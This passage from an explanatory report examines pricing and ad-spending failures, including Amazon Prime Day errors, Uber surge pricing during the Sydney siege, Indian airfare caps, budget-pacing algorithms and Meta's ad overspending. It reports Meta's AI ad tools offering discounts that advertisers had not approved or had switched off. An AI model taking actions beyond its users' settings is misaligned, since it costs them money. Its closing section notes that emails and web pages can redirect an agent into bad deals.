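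The cause remains unclear, but Amazon's system seems to have applied the same final price to many products, not the same discount. DansDeals (2019), a blog for bargain hunters, reported that a Sony camera kit cost $94.48 after $628 in Prime Day savings. Taking $628 off a $13,000 lens would leave more than $12,000. The most expensive items were available for only about 40 minutes, overnight in the US. Gizmodo found that Amazon had cancelled some orders, while one buyer claimed to have received five of the $13,000 lenses. Two months later, according to DansDeals, Amazon decided to honour the orders.

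Sometimes a program misuses correct data. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, offers advertisers an AI tool that adjusts the promotions shown in their ads. *Meta’s Ad Platform Is Going Haywire In Time For The Holidays (Again)* (AdExchanger, 2025) reports that two advertisers said Meta had switched the tool on without their asking. They said it sometimes took old sale prices from an account and made them the default offer, usually favouring bigger discounts. David Herrmann, who runs an advertising agency, wrote on X that the tool had advertised 100% off because the account contained codes for sending free gifts.

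Those codes were real and the data was accurate, but the tool had no information showing that the codes were meant for a few chosen recipients. If it does favour bigger discounts, any account with a gift code is at risk, because no ordinary offer can beat 100%. This case relies on one person's post, and AdExchanger gives no figure for any loss. A limit on the size of discount the tool could advertise would have prevented the advertisement, whether or not the tool could distinguish gift codes from sale codes.

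### Many sellers, one supplier

The RepricerExpress sellers were separate businesses with different products, but they all depended on one company's software. Suppose 2,000 sellers each use a repricer that fails for one hour a year. If each seller used a different program, five or six of them would have a failure on a typical day, whereas a single shared program would fail for all 2,000 in the same hour. The total number of failed hours is the same, but the shared failure would send Amazon's support staff a year's worth of cancellation requests in one evening. Sellers would wait longer for help while the warehouses kept shipping, and a supplier the size of RepricerExpress could hardly compensate everyone at once.

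Switching to another repricer removes only part of this risk. The 2014 incident didn't affect Feedvisor's customers, but the false shipping charge affected users of several competing repricers because all of them read Amazon's feed. Ben-David claimed that errors like RepricerExpress's were impossible at Feedvisor because it checked each price against the seller's limits several times, but repeated checks don't help if they all use the same wrong shipping charge.

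An advantage of a shared supplier is that it can repair every account from one place, as RepricerExpress did that night. It can also release changes gradually. Informed was doing so in April 2018, and most of the 200 affected users had the fault for only part of the week. But a supplier can stagger only its own changes, and a fault in Amazon's feed can reach all the supplier's customers at once.

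## Surge pricing in emergencies

Pricing software can also do harm when its data are correct and its rule works as designed. In December 2014, a gunman took 17 people hostage in a café in central Sydney, and Uber's fares out of the area quadrupled. The software detected a shortage of drivers but had no information about why so many people wanted to leave.

### How the surge multiplier works

Uber calculates a standard fare from the time and distance of a trip, then multiplies it by a surge multiplier. The multiplier is 1 when drivers are plentiful, rises when they are scarce, and falls as the shortage eases. According to *The Effects of Uber's Surge Pricing* by Hall, Kendrick and Nosko, the app shows the rider the higher price, and the rider has to accept it before the request goes to nearby drivers.

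The study follows one ordinary surge in March 2015, after a sold-out concert at Madison Square Garden in New York. Up to four times as many people as usual opened the app. The multiplier ranged from 1 to 1.8 over 75 minutes. It stayed at each raised level for either 5 or 15 minutes, so the program probably recalculated it every five minutes. The number of drivers in the area rose, at most doubling, although some may have come because they knew when the concert ended. Riders who accepted the price waited 2.6 minutes on average, and the share of requests that ended in a ride didn't fall.

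Hall and colleagues don't give the formula, but an invented example shows why prices rise so high in an emergency. Suppose 90 people want a ride at the standard fare and 30 drivers are free. With each increase of 0.1 in the multiplier, four people give up and two more drivers become available. The price stops rising at a multiplier of 2, when 50 people still want a ride and 50 drivers are available.

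Now suppose the same 90 people are fleeing a gunman. Hardly any of them can wait, and drivers are reluctant to go near the place. With each increase of 0.1 in the multiplier, only one rider gives up and only one more driver comes. The multiplier has to reach 4 before the numbers of riders and drivers match, at 60 each. The price goes higher than after a concert because the riders have no good alternative.

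### Sydney, December 2014

During the siege, Uber briefly charged at least A$100 (US$82) for a ride out of the city centre, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED. Uber's Sydney branch defended the increase on Twitter, saying it was "to encourage more drivers to come online". After an outcry, the company offered free rides out of the area and agreed to refund users up to A$200, CNNMoney (2014) reported. It apologised to its Sydney customers by email on December 24, according to The Next Web's *Uber apologizes for raising fares during the Sydney Siege* (2014).

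The tweet shows that Uber's staff knew about the siege while fares were still high. They at first supported the formula's prices, so the program's lack of information was only part of the failure. Uber had no rule for Sydney requiring staff to limit prices in an emergency. The refunds were also an incomplete remedy, since they could repay people who had taken a ride but not help anyone who saw a price of A$100 and walked instead.

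### The New York formula

Uber already had an emergency rule for cities in the United States. In July 2014, it signed a price-limit agreement with New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, after criticism of its prices during storms such as Hurricane Sandy in 2012. New York has banned "unconscionably excessive prices" for essential goods and services during abnormal market disruptions since the late 1970s, when heating oil prices were rising. The law's definition, quoted in Virtanen's *NY reaches price limit deal with car service Uber*, covers disruptions caused by storms, power failures, strikes, war or other events, but only if the governor has declared a state of emergency.

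The agreement ran for three years, according to Fox Business' *Car Service Uber, New York AG Reach Deal on Emergency Pricing*, and Uber adopted the same cap nationally. Uber's *Partnership with American Red Cross to Support Cities and Citizens During Disasters* sets out the formula. For each city, Uber takes the previous two months, excluding emergencies, and drops the three days with the highest prices. The highest price on the remaining days becomes the cap. Uber also promised to donate its 20% commission on surge trips during disasters.

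Suppose the highest multipliers of the past two months, each from a different day, were 4.2, 3.6, 3.1, 2.5 and 2.4. Uber drops the first three, so the cap is 2.5. A ride with a standard fare of $20 can then cost at most $50, even if the shortage would otherwise push the multiplier to 4 and the fare to $80.

Dropping three days keeps a few unusually high prices from setting the cap, but a fourth expensive day affects it. If the list also included a day at 3.5, the cap would rise to 3.1 and the maximum price of the same ride to $62. A reader commenting on Leff's *Uber Agrees to End Surge Pricing During NY Emergencies* pointed out that this gives Uber a reason to charge more during ordinary rainy rush hours.

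Uber applied the formula in January 2015, when a blizzard approached the north-eastern United States. Governors had declared emergencies before the worst of the snow arrived, so the caps were ready in time. Uber capped fares at 2.8 times the usual rate in New York and 2.9 times in Boston, while Lyft limited its fares to double the usual rate, Fortune (2015) reported. New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, said it was "immoral to charge people extra because there's a natural disaster going on", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber, learning from Sandy, caps surge pricing during blizzard*.

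### The case against caps

Leff objects that under the New York agreement, drivers will stay at home if Uber can't pay them more, and people will be left without rides. The invented emergency shows how this could happen. A cap of 2 makes the fare half what it would be without a cap, but 80 people want a ride and only 40 drivers turn up, so 40 people travel instead of 60. A cap of 2.8 prevents fewer rides, since 48 drivers turn up.

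Surge pricing can also benefit riders as a group. Olin Business School's *Research finds Uber’s surge pricing benefits customers and drivers* (2017) describes a mathematical model by Gérard Cachon, Kaitlin Daniels and Ruben Lobel. When demand is high and taxis can't serve everyone, riders in the model gain because they can get a car, even though they pay more.

At 1:24 a.m. on January 1, 2015, a technical fault shut down Uber's surge system across New York City for 26 minutes, which gave Hall and colleagues a chance to see what happens without surge pricing. In the area around Madison Square Garden, the multiplier fell from 2.7 to 1. Comparisons of times with and without a surge are usually hard to learn from, because demand differs too. This fault was unrelated to demand and happened on one of the busiest nights of the year, so the researchers could compare the same night before and during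 the outage. They also compared the outage with the night of the concert.

Riders quickly took the available cars, expected waits rose to 8 minutes, and the share of requests that ended in a ride fell steeply. The paper by Hall and colleagues is inconsistent about how far it fell. Its text says that most riders "were left without a ride at all", but its abstract puts the share of unfulfilled requests at 25%, which would mean that most riders got one. According to Business Insider's *These elegant charts show why Uber's hated surge pricing*, the paper's chart shows that fewer than 20% of requests succeeded, so the abstract's 25% may be the share of requests that were fulfilled.

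Hall and Kendrick worked for Uber, and Nosko, a professor at the University of Chicago, used the company's internal data for the study, though Uber didn't pay him. Fortune (2015) presented the work as an attempt to argue that Uber's price increases were good for passengers. Hall, Kendrick and Nosko acknowledge that the fault also stopped Uber from collecting data on drivers, so their claim that drivers stayed away is a guess. The requests may have failed because the price drop brought in more riders.

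A later Uber study, *Surge Pricing Moves Uber's Driver-Partners*, partly fills this gap. During another outage, some drivers in ten cities couldn't see the map of surge prices. The study compared them with drivers who could, and found that seeing the map explained 10% to 60% of drivers' decisions about where to go. Higher prices therefore attract drivers who are already working, at least on ordinary days. They might attract fewer drivers towards a gunman, and it isn't obvious that a company should encourage drivers to go there.

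The New Year's Eve result is good evidence against abolishing surge pricing on a busy night, but much weaker evidence against capping it in an emergency. The outage removed the whole surge at once, whereas the cap of 2.8 that Uber applied in New York less than four weeks later would have left a multiplier of 2.7 unchanged.

There is also a disagreement about values, which data from an outage cannot settle. Hall and colleagues judge the results by total surplus, the combined gains to riders and drivers, with a rider's gain measured by willingness to pay. By that measure, giving a car to a wealthy person in no danger can count as a better result than giving it to a poor person standing outside the café. This matters less after a concert, when people who decline the surge price can wait or take the subway.

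A company can raise drivers' pay without raising riders' fares. If Uber paid drivers four times the usual rate in the hypothetical emergency but charged riders the standard $20, 60 drivers would still come. The subsidy would cost $60 a ride, or $3,600 in total, ignoring commission. Thirty of the 90 people would still not get a ride, but the reason would be a shortage of drivers rather than the fare.

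### An hour before anyone noticed

New York's trigger, an emergency declaration by the governor, works for a blizzard that forecasters can predict, but the governor has no time to declare an emergency before a bombing or shooting. After a bombing in Manhattan in September 2016, riders complained of surge fares and Uber appeared to be refunding them, according to Fortune (2016). Uber had posted a message very soon after news of the explosion, so some of the complaints may have been mistaken or about earlier trips. Uber also switched off surge pricing and refunded riders after a shooting on the Brooklyn subway in April 2022, but only once fares had jumped, according to City A.M.'s *Uber and Lyft U-turn following New York shooting surge charge*.

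Engadget's *Uber pledges to cap trip pricing during major emergencies* (2018) describes how Uber moved decisions about emergency pricing from its local offices to a central security team. The team watches for emergencies around the clock, caps prices, and refunds charges made before it recognised the crisis. Uber has four security centres around the world, whose staff can act when they suspect a major emergency has occurred, without waiting for a government to declare one.

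The centres still depend on someone noticing an emergency. On March 8, 2023, Sydney's trains stopped in the afternoon, and one stranded passenger reported a fare of A$216 for a ride that usually cost A$20. The surge ran from 2:45 to 3:45 p.m., according to The New Daily (2023). Uber said the state transport agency had warned it of earlier disruptions but not this one. Once its staff knew, Uber lowered and capped prices and promised refunds.

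AI experts quoted in SBS's *'One line of code' could have fixed Uber's surge pricing* said the algorithm could easily have prevented the surge. They are right about the most extreme fares, because a price ceiling of three times the standard fare would have limited the A$20 ride to A$60, whether or not anyone knew about the trains. But that ceiling would also apply on New Year's Eve, when it might leave more people without a ride. A company can set a lower limit if it applies only for a few hours in an emergency, but it then needs a way to know when an emergency has begun. A live feed of train data would help it detect a rail failure but not a siege.

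New South Wales instead relies on people contacting each other. A 2023 agreement set up a direct line between the state's transport control centre and Uber's security centre, according to NSW Government's *The Minns Labor Government and Uber reach Australian first agreement*. Uber limits surge pricing in the affected area until other transport is in place and demand has fallen. Fares can still rise to twice the regular rate to attract drivers, according to AAP. The cap was in force for two days during a rail dispute in January 2025, an Uber spokesman confirmed to Countryman.

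### Airfares in India

Airlines face the same problem when one carrier cancels many flights and its passengers look for seats elsewhere. In December 2025, IndiGo, India's largest airline, cancelled thousands of flights within a few days. Arabian Business reported that fares on domestic routes rose more than tenfold. On December 6, three days after the mass cancellations began, the government ordered every airline to cap its fares (Fatimah, 2025, *India orders airlines to cap fares amid IndiGo traffic chaos*).

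Kerala Kaumudi's *IndiGo crisis* (2025) lists the limits:

| Length of journey | Highest fare (rupees) |
|---|---|
| up to 500 km | 7,500 |
| up to 1,000 km | 12,000 |
| up to 1,500 km | 15,000 |
| more than 1,500 km | 18,000 |

A limit in rupees is easier to check than a multiple of the normal fare, because nobody has to establish the normal fare. The normal fare for a taxi ride has also become harder to establish. Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* (2026) found that Uber and Lyft show different customers very different prices for the same trip. If one rider's usual price is $20 and another's is $30, a cap at twice the regular fare could mean $40 or $60.

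Fixed fare caps also have drawbacks. Air India and its budget airline had already capped economy fares on non-stop domestic flights from December 4, but said it was "not technically possible" to cap every combination of flights, The Federal reported. The government's caps stayed in place for more than three months, until it withdrew them on March 23, 2026, because the situation had stabilised, according to Khaleej Times' *India withdraws temporary domestic airfare caps from March 23* (2026). By then, disruption from the Iran war had raised the airlines' costs, and a fixed cap doesn't rise with costs unless someone changes it.

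India has since written new rules on airfares in emergencies. *Govt gets power to intervene in airline fares amid high prices* (Waje, 2026) reports that the government can give airlines directions on fares in an "extraordinary situation". The directions must be proportionate and last only for a stated period. The rules move this power from the aviation regulator to the central government and don't create a routine cap, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre can step in on airfares in rare cases, say new rules* (2026).

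The rules apply from 2027 but don't define an extraordinary situation. Critics quoted in *New Airfare Regulations* (Gajara, 2026) say this could limit the rules' effect. Festival fares had reportedly risen by more than 450% that autumn, and an airline can't tell from the rules whether a festival would count. New York's definition is much clearer, since it depends on whether the governor has declared an emergency, but it would have done nothing in the first hours of a siege. However precise the definition is, it doesn't give the pricing program the missing information. Someone who knows what is happening has to be able to declare the emergency and lower the limit immediately, even if a government confirms the decision only later.

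## How advertising systems spend a budget, and how they overspend it

Unlike a rider, who sees a surge fare before accepting it, an advertiser who uses automated bidding approves a budget and a goal in advance, and the software then buys thousands of ad showings without further approval. Two calculations normally limit spending. One spreads the budget over the day, and the other limits the average advertising cost per sale. Both seem to have failed at Meta in the early hours of April 23, 2023.

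### From budget to bid

*A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (Chen, 2025) follows one campaign through LinkedIn's advertising system. The advertiser wants clicks from machine learning engineers and sets a budget of $1,000. Whenever someone opens LinkedIn, the system finds the campaigns aimed at that person and enters them in an auction for the open ad places in the feed. The auction ranks campaigns mainly by how likely the person is to click and how much each campaign bids. A campaign that bids $2 a click for a person with a 1% chance of clicking is effectively offering 2 cents to show the ad once. Advertisers call the price per thousand showings the CPM, which here is $20.

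A budget makes bidding harder. If the plumber from the earlier example bids the full value of every click, the day's $200 may be gone by mid-morning, and people whose pipes burst in the afternoon will not see the advertisement. Platforms therefore use pacing, which spreads the budget over the day. Some systems do this by entering only a fraction of the auctions, while others enter every auction but lower their bids.

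Balseiro and Gur's *Learning in Repeated Auctions with Budgets* introduced a family of bid-lowering methods called adaptive pacing. Gaitonde, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions*, write out the rule in full. The bid is v / (1 + μ), the same formula as before, with the brake written μ instead of α. After each auction, the software adjusts the brake:

new μ = old μ + ε × (amount just paid − target)

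The target is the budget divided by the number of auctions, and ε is a small number that sets how sharply the brake responds. The brake can't go below zero, so the software never bids more than v. It also never bids more than the money left.

Suppose a booking is worth $60 to the plumber and one click in 20 leads to a booking, so a click is worth $3. There are 200 auctions a day, each for one click, so the target is $1 an auction. The strongest competitor always bids $2, the winner pays the runner-up's bid, and ε is 0.2.

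| Auction | μ | Bid | Result | New μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $3.00 | wins, pays $2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | $2.50 | wins, pays $2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | $2.14 | wins, pays $2 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.6 | $1.88 | loses, pays nothing | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.4 | $2.14 | wins, pays $2 | 0.6 |

From then on the plumber wins every second auction and spends $1 an auction on average. The budget lasts until the last few auctions and buys about 100 clicks, which lead to five bookings at an advertising cost of $40 each.

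Balseiro and Gur proved that this rule can't exhaust a budget much too early, whatever the competitors bid. If μ is capped at 2 in this example, the money runs out at most 13 auctions before the end of the day. A budget that runs out early in the morning is therefore a sign that the pacing has failed, or that the program's estimate of the number of auctions was far too low.

Pacing programs also react to each other, since nearly all advertisers on the big platforms use them. But they are less prone to spirals than the booksellers' repricers, because when rising prices make a program spend faster, it lowers its next bid. Gaitonde and colleagues show that even if the bids never settle, the advertisers together get at least half of the best achievable value, apart from an error that becomes negligible over many auctions. This measure counts each advertiser's value only up to its budget.

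None of this protects an advertiser whose program overestimates v, the value of a click. The program can still buy worthless clicks at a steady rate all day.

### What a cost cap adds

Pacing controls how fast the software spends the budget, not what the budget buys. If the plumber's competitor raises its bid to $2.50, the plumber can still win, because a click is worth $3. The software will spend the same $200 on 80 clicks and get four bookings at a cost of $50 each.

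A plumber who doesn't want to pay $50 for a booking can set a cost cap, which limits the cost per result. *A Lightweight MPC Bidding Framework for Brand Auction Ads* (2026) treats the cap as a second constraint alongside the budget, requiring the average cost per conversion to stay at or below it. *Constrained Auto-Bidding via Generative Response Modeling* (2026) calculates a bid for each constraint separately and uses the lower one. With a $40 cap and one booking per 20 clicks, the plumber can afford $2 a click. If clicks sell for $2.50, the software loses every auction and spends none of the $200 budget. A tight cost cap can therefore keep spending far below the budget for months.

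The cap applies to an average, which leaves some room for waste. *Constrained Auto-Bidding via Generative Response Modeling* keeps track of that room with a quantity called slack:

slack = cap × conversions so far − money spent so far

A shop that caps its average advertising cost per sale at $40 and has made 20 sales at an average cost of $25 could spend another $300 without making a sale. Its average cost would rise to $40, which is still within the cap.

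False conversion data makes the slack look larger than it is. If the plumber has had five bookings and spent $180, the slack is $20, but the double-counting fault described earlier makes it appear to be $220.

Late data can also cause overspending. Suppose a shop spends $100 an hour on clicks, and its sales appear in the advertising system three hours after the click. If the checkout page breaks at noon, reported sales look normal until 3 p.m., by which time the shop has spent $300 on clicks that couldn't lead to a sale. At $10,000 an hour, the same delay costs $30,000. Delays can also make bidding software too cautious, because recent clicks seem to produce fewer sales than they eventually will. Software that corrects for this by assuming more sales are on the way will keep bidding for a while even when no more are coming.

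### April 23, 2023

Meta reported on its status page that the trouble began at 1 a.m. Pacific time (4 a.m. in New York), according to a copy of the notice in Value Added Resource's *Facebook Ads Glitch Sends Brands Into Panic* (2023). AdExchanger's *More Than A Bug?* puts the overspending between roughly 2 and 8 a.m. New York time, so it may have started two hours earlier than Meta reported. Meta's notice described "higher variability in spend and delivery", mainly on Facebook, and listed the campaigns most likely to have problems as those seeking sales on an advertiser's own website, app installations, messages or a certain return on spending.

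While it looked for the cause, Meta stopped showing advertisements on its Audience Network, which places them in other companies' apps. It changed the status to "Resolved" at 7:40 p.m. New York time, which was after midnight in Ireland, according to MediaPost's *System Glitch Causes Significant Facebook Advertising Overspend*. Silicon Republic, an Irish publication, also reported that the problem ended after midnight, nearly 16 hours after Meta detected it. Many advertisers had lost their day's money long before the problem ended.

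Meta never published a technical explanation. Search Engine Land's *A catastrophic Meta bug caused overspending, higher-than-average CPA’s* reported that Meta told a group of Facebook advertisers the root cause was "a problem with an automated system". A Meta spokesperson told Gizmodo that a "miscalibration" had made campaigns with certain sales objectives spend faster.

Four advertisers told AdExchanger that Meta's sales representatives had told them privately that the fault came at least partly from web-to-app optimisation, a product for winning conversions across an advertiser's website and app. AdExchanger's *This Is What Caused Meta’s Overspending Glitch* adds that cost caps stopped applying and that nearly worthless showings sold at very high CPMs. How a fault in one product could disable the caps is unknown. It may have inflated the predicted number of conversions, in which case the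 software would have bid far too much while the predicted cost per conversion stayed under each cap. This is a guess, though it would fit the word "miscalibration".

Three companies that analyse advertising data published figures from their own customers:

| Data company | Sample | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Varos | more than 3,000 online shops and consumer brands | CPM at least doubled for about 36%, and rose significantly for another third |
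| Triple Whale | about 2,300 US shops | average spending 147% above a typical Sunday |
| Proxima | 108 companies | a whole day's budget spent in the first few hours |

The Varos and Proxima figures come from CNBC's *Meta just suffered a major Facebook ad glitch* (2023). Triple Whale also wrote that spending that day was about $3.7 million while clicks were "absolutely flat". If both of its figures describe the same shops, they normally spent $1.5 million in total, and the failure added $2.2 million, or about $950 a shop. Each click cost about two and a half times as much as usual. These companies' customers may not be typical advertisers, but the figures are better evidence than the complaints on social media because they come from many accounts.

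Prices rose because the extra money was bid on the same number of viewers at four in the morning. Yarden Shaked, the chief executive of Varos, called it a "bidding war for nothing" and compared it to shoppers fighting over an old toaster. The shared fault probably raised prices further. When the winner pays the runner-up's bid, a single program that bids ten times too much still pays an ordinary price. But if thousands of programs bid too much together, the runner-up's bid is inflated too, and the winner pays that inflated price.

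Alex Gorlick, who runs a marketing agency, told CNBC that one client had spent 90% of its daily budget by 9 a.m. and that his clients were paying roughly triple the usual amount for each customer. At an even pace, the client would have spent 37.5% by then. Some larger brands did well later in the day, after other companies had switched off their campaigns, reducing competition.

### A $50,000 budget

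One advertiser had a daily budget of $50,000 on Meta but usually spent $2,000 to $3,000 on a Sunday, according to account data that AdExchanger saw. Spending $5,000 on a Sunday would have prompted the company to investigate. At 9 a.m. on April 23, the marketer found frantic messages from the company's agency on his phone. The account had already spent $60,000, with almost no conversions or website traffic.

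The budget was so high because the company never expected to reach it. AdExchanger explains that advertisers want their campaigns to continue if a celebrity praises the product on television, so they may set the daily budget at 10 to 20 times what they plan to spend. They rely on a tight cost cap, $20.80 per conversion in AdExchanger's example, to keep ordinary spending low. At that price, $60,000 should have brought in almost 2,900 sales.

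The company usually spent about $100 an hour on Sundays. Its full budget, spread evenly over 24 hours, would be about $2,080 an hour. If it spent the $60,000 in the six hours that AdExchanger gives for the overspending, it spent $10,000 an hour. By this rough calculation, the loss of the cost cap multiplied hourly spending by about 20, and the failure of pacing multiplied it by about another five.

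If the cost cap alone had failed, the company would have spent about $18,750 by 9 a.m. It would still have wasted a week's advertising money, but the marketer could have paused the campaign with more than $31,000 of the budget left. A good pacing system spends less than an even share at night, when few people are online, so the pacing failure probably caused more of the overspending than this calculation shows.

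A smaller business had an even larger loss relative to its usual spending. AdExchanger's *How Meta Has (Or Hasn’t) Responded To A Major Account Overspend Error* describes a woman who sells homemade clothes and usually spends $50 to $150 on Meta on a Sunday. She had set a daily budget of $10,000 in case an influencer mentioned her, and had turned on web-to-app optimisation because Meta recommended it. Her account spent $12,500, at least 83 times the usual amount. She said the traffic would have been a below-average return on $100.

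### Meta's account and the advertisers'

Meta denied the most serious accusations. In Gizmodo's *Facebook’s Ad System Went Nuts and Ripped Off Customers*, its spokesperson said the company had no evidence that it had charged for advertisements nobody saw or exceeded daily budgets by more than the 25% its rules then allowed.

The two detailed cases support Meta on the second point. The first advertiser's $60,000 was 120% of its budget, and the clothes seller's $12,500 was exactly 125% of hers. Other advertisers told AdExchanger that campaigns had spent more than double their daily cap, and Search Engine Land reported claims of four times the daily budget. These figures come from the advertisers, without published account records. Some of them may have been comparing the bill with what they had meant to spend. A business that normally spends $3,000 a day could honestly describe $12,000 as four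 times its budget, even if it had entered $10,000 in Meta's system.

Meta's claim is therefore probably right for most accounts, but it doesn't address the advertisers' main complaint. A chief marketing officer quoted in AdExchanger's *Meta Has Lost The Pulse Of Its Customer Base* said that just reaching the daily budget had put his department in a bind, because the money had brought in nothing. He had agreed to spend that much only if sales came with it.

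AdExchanger argues that the daily budgets could have failed with little harm if the cost caps had worked. That is true only while the software predicts and counts sales correctly. The daily budget was much too high for these businesses, but it limited the clothes seller's loss to $12,500.

The sources disagree on whether cost caps worked. CNBC reports Proxima's finding that companies with cost caps avoided the problem, while AdExchanger reports that the caps stopped working. Both could be right if the caps failed only in accounts that used web-to-app optimisation and few of Proxima's 108 companies used it. AdExchanger's evidence is somewhat stronger because it describes particular accounts that overspent despite relying on caps. MediaPost's *Advertisers Advised To Pursue Meta For Refunds For Delivery, Overspend Glitch* also says that capped campaigns avoided the problem, but its only evidence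 is CNBC's report.

Estimates of the total are weak. AdExchanger first reported tens of millions of dollars, then said two weeks later that hundreds of millions was likely. A total of $100 million would require about 105,000 affected businesses at Triple Whale's average of about $950 a shop. That is possible, since Silicon Republic puts active Facebook advertisers at roughly 3 million, but nobody outside Meta knows how many accounts had the fault. Barry Hott, a marketing consultant, told CNBC that the overall impact might be "pretty small" by the standards of Meta's occasional large errors. Meta began refunding some advertisers on May 12, according to Search Engine Land's *Meta starts refunding advertisers for overspending glitch*, but it hasn't published a total.

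### The failures of 2024

On February 14, 2024, RC Williams, co-founder of a Philadelphia marketing agency, found that Meta had spent about 75% of two clients' daily budgets in under a couple of hours. The Verge's *Meta’s ‘set it and forget it’ AI ad tools are misfiring* (2024) reports that the cost per thousand showings (CPM), usually less than $28, had risen to about $250. At that price, $1,000 buys about 4,000 showings instead of at least 35,700. The advertisements brought in almost no revenue.

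Both clients used Advantage Plus shopping campaigns, in which the advertiser supplies the pictures, a goal and a budget, and Meta's software does most of the rest. Meta acknowledged a bug on that day but didn't tell Williams what had happened. He said the tool overspent repeatedly in the following weeks and ignored the cost caps he had set. By early April his agency had gone back to setting up campaigns by hand, which took 10 to 20 minutes longer per campaign.

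Search Engine Land's *Meta apologizes after ad error causes campaigns to overspend by 'thousands'* may describe the same February fault. Hott drafted a complaint to Meta for advertisers to send. It said that their campaigns had overspent their budgets and "seemed to ignore their cost caps". Hott's complaint and Williams's account together make the reports of failed caps in 2023 more believable.

Ashvin Melwani, co-founder of the supplement brand Obvi, reported the sharpest jump. In March 2024, hourly spending on three of his campaigns nearly quadrupled in the last few hours of a day and took him $9,200 over budget. A few weeks later, he told Marketing Brew for *‘It can crush our business’*, a campaign that had been spending about $280 an hour spent $6,000 in one hour. That was 21 times its usual rate and almost as much as it normally spent in a day.

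A pacing system can produce a burst of spending late in the day even when it works as designed. If it recalculates its hourly target from the money left, a campaign with $1,200 and two hours left will have a target of $600 an hour, even if it began the day at $100 an hour. This might explain why Melwani's first problem came late in the day, but it doesn't explain why his campaigns went over budget.

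These are all advertisers' own figures. David Herrmann, the agency owner who later reported the 100% discount, estimated that a fault in June 2024 cost his clients $300,000 to $400,000, but Marketing Brew couldn't verify this. Harry Delmege, another marketer, put one client's loss in the "high-five-figure" range after Meta's software began showing a fashion brand's advertisements mostly to people over 65, though he wasn't sure this was a bug. A campaign can perform badly because the advertisement is poor or the market has changed, so a bad month is much weaker evidence of a fault than a sudden jump within an hour.

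Meta told Marketing Brew that its system was working as expected for the vast majority of advertisers and that it had fewer disruptions than a year earlier. Meta's status site listed at least a dozen disruptions between late May and the article's publication, four of them major. Both statements can be true, since the number of disruptions doesn't show how much money any of them cost.

### Late 2025 and 2026

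In the autumn of 2025, advertisers again reported that Meta was using up their daily budgets in the first hour of the day, often between 1 and 2 a.m. in the region they were targeting. Some campaigns spent 150% or more of the daily budget in that hour, according to AdExchanger, which spoke to ten anonymous advertisers. Meta had loosened its rules by then and allowed at least that much spending in a day. The traffic was poor, and no money was left when the intended customers woke up.

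In some campaigns, CPMs fell to about $10 from the $30 to $60 usual for campaigns of that kind, almost the opposite of the 2023 symptom. The system seemed to be buying large numbers of cheap showings for advertisers who had asked for sales. A $200 budget buys 5,000 showings at $40 per thousand and 20,000 at $10, so a report on showings would have looked excellent. An alarm for high CPMs would have worked in April 2023 but missed this problem. The cost per sale would have revealed it, but only after sales had had time to come in.

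Meta said it had fixed a few technical bugs and saw no further concerning trends, but six of the advertisers said major problems continued afterward. It was also harder to argue for a refund because the advertisements had actually run.

Records for 2026 list many disruptions but include little about money. IsDown, a service that tracks other companies' status pages, logged at least six problems with Meta's advertising delivery between January and August. IsDown's *Outage in Meta Ads* (2026) describes one that lasted about two hours on the night of January 8. The shortest, on February 9, lasted 21 minutes according to IsDown's *Outage in Facebook Ads Manager* (2026), and IsDown lists another on May 5 as lasting 3.3 hours. Meta said only in its notices that an issue "may be impacting ad delivery", which could mean that campaigns spent too much or that they didn't run at all.

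A larger outage on June 12 logged users out of Facebook and disrupted Ads Manager, the page where advertisers control their campaigns. Tech Times' *Facebook Down for 100,000-Plus Users* (2026) advised advertisers to pause their campaigns immediately, but gave no figures for overspending. Such an outage can be a problem even if the bidding software works properly, because advertisers may have trouble pausing their campaigns.

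*Meta's AI ads included unapproved discounts* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports a complaint from November 2026 that Meta's AI advertising tools had offered customers discounts even when the advertiser had turned promotions off. A year earlier, advertisers had complained that Meta switched on its promotions tool without their asking. A shop that honours an unapproved discount loses money, although it hasn't overspent on advertising. As with the failure of the cost caps, the advertiser had set the right limit and the platform's own software was responsible for obeying it.

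No incident reported in 2026 comes close in size to the one in April 2023. That is mildly reassuring, but the 2025 reports came from advertisers who were afraid to criticise Meta publicly, and smaller losses could easily go unreported.

### Google's yellow rectangle

On the evening of December 4, 2018, a plain yellow rectangle filled advertising space on websites and apps across the United States and Australia for 45 minutes. Google had been showing trainees how to use its ad-buying system, and one of them "went further than intended" and submitted a live order, according to the BBC's *Google trainee puts up dummy advert by mistake*.

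Neowin's *Google trainee potentially causes firm $10 million in losses after goof* puts the order's CPM at more than $25, compared with the usual $2 to $4. AdExchanger's *Multimillion-Dollar Oops! Google Will Pay Publishers* puts it at more than $20. Either price was high enough to outbid other buyers. At Mediavine, which manages advertising for websites, hourly spending rose by 840%.

AdExchanger could confirm $1.6 million of spending, or about $36,000 a minute. Its sources estimated that the total may have exceeded $10 million, based on how many publishers they knew had shown the advertisement. The Financial Times also suggested a total of about $10 million. Google agreed to pay the publishers but didn't disclose the amount.

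Nothing in the reports suggests that the bidding software malfunctioned. It carried out an order with a very high price. In Meta's case, the advertisers had given sensible instructions and the software didn't follow them. Google's error also ran up losses much faster, costing at least $1.6 million in 45 minutes. At that rate, about $360,000 would have been lost even if someone had stopped it after ten minutes.

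A limit on the bid would have reduced the loss but not prevented it. The confirmed $1.6 million bought about 80 million showings at $20 per thousand. At a maximum of $4 per thousand, the same showings would have cost at most $320,000, and the order would have lost some of the auctions. To prevent the loss completely, Google would have had to give its trainees an account that couldn't spend real money.

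## AI agents that buy, sell and run up bills

A bidding program can overspend, but only on advertising. An AI agent with a web browser and a saved card can order eggs, rent servers or buy a membership, because a language model chooses each step as the agent works.

A basic AI agent runs in a loop. A program sends the model the owner's request, a list of tools such as a browser or an email account, and a record of what has happened so far. The model replies with the next step, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the record. The program then sends everything to the model again, and this repeats until the model reports that the job is done. Unless someone adds a limit, the loop can run for any number of steps.

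A repricer takes only numbers from a competitor, but an agent's record also includes suppliers' emails, customers' messages and web pages, any of which can change what the agent does next. The model can also keep retrying a failed step, which helps when the fault is temporary but otherwise runs up the bill.

Agents have overspent in four main ways, and each has a rough counterpart in older software.

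| Way of overspending | What happens | Closest older failure |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion by others | someone talks the agent into a bad deal | repricers accepting a false shipping charge |
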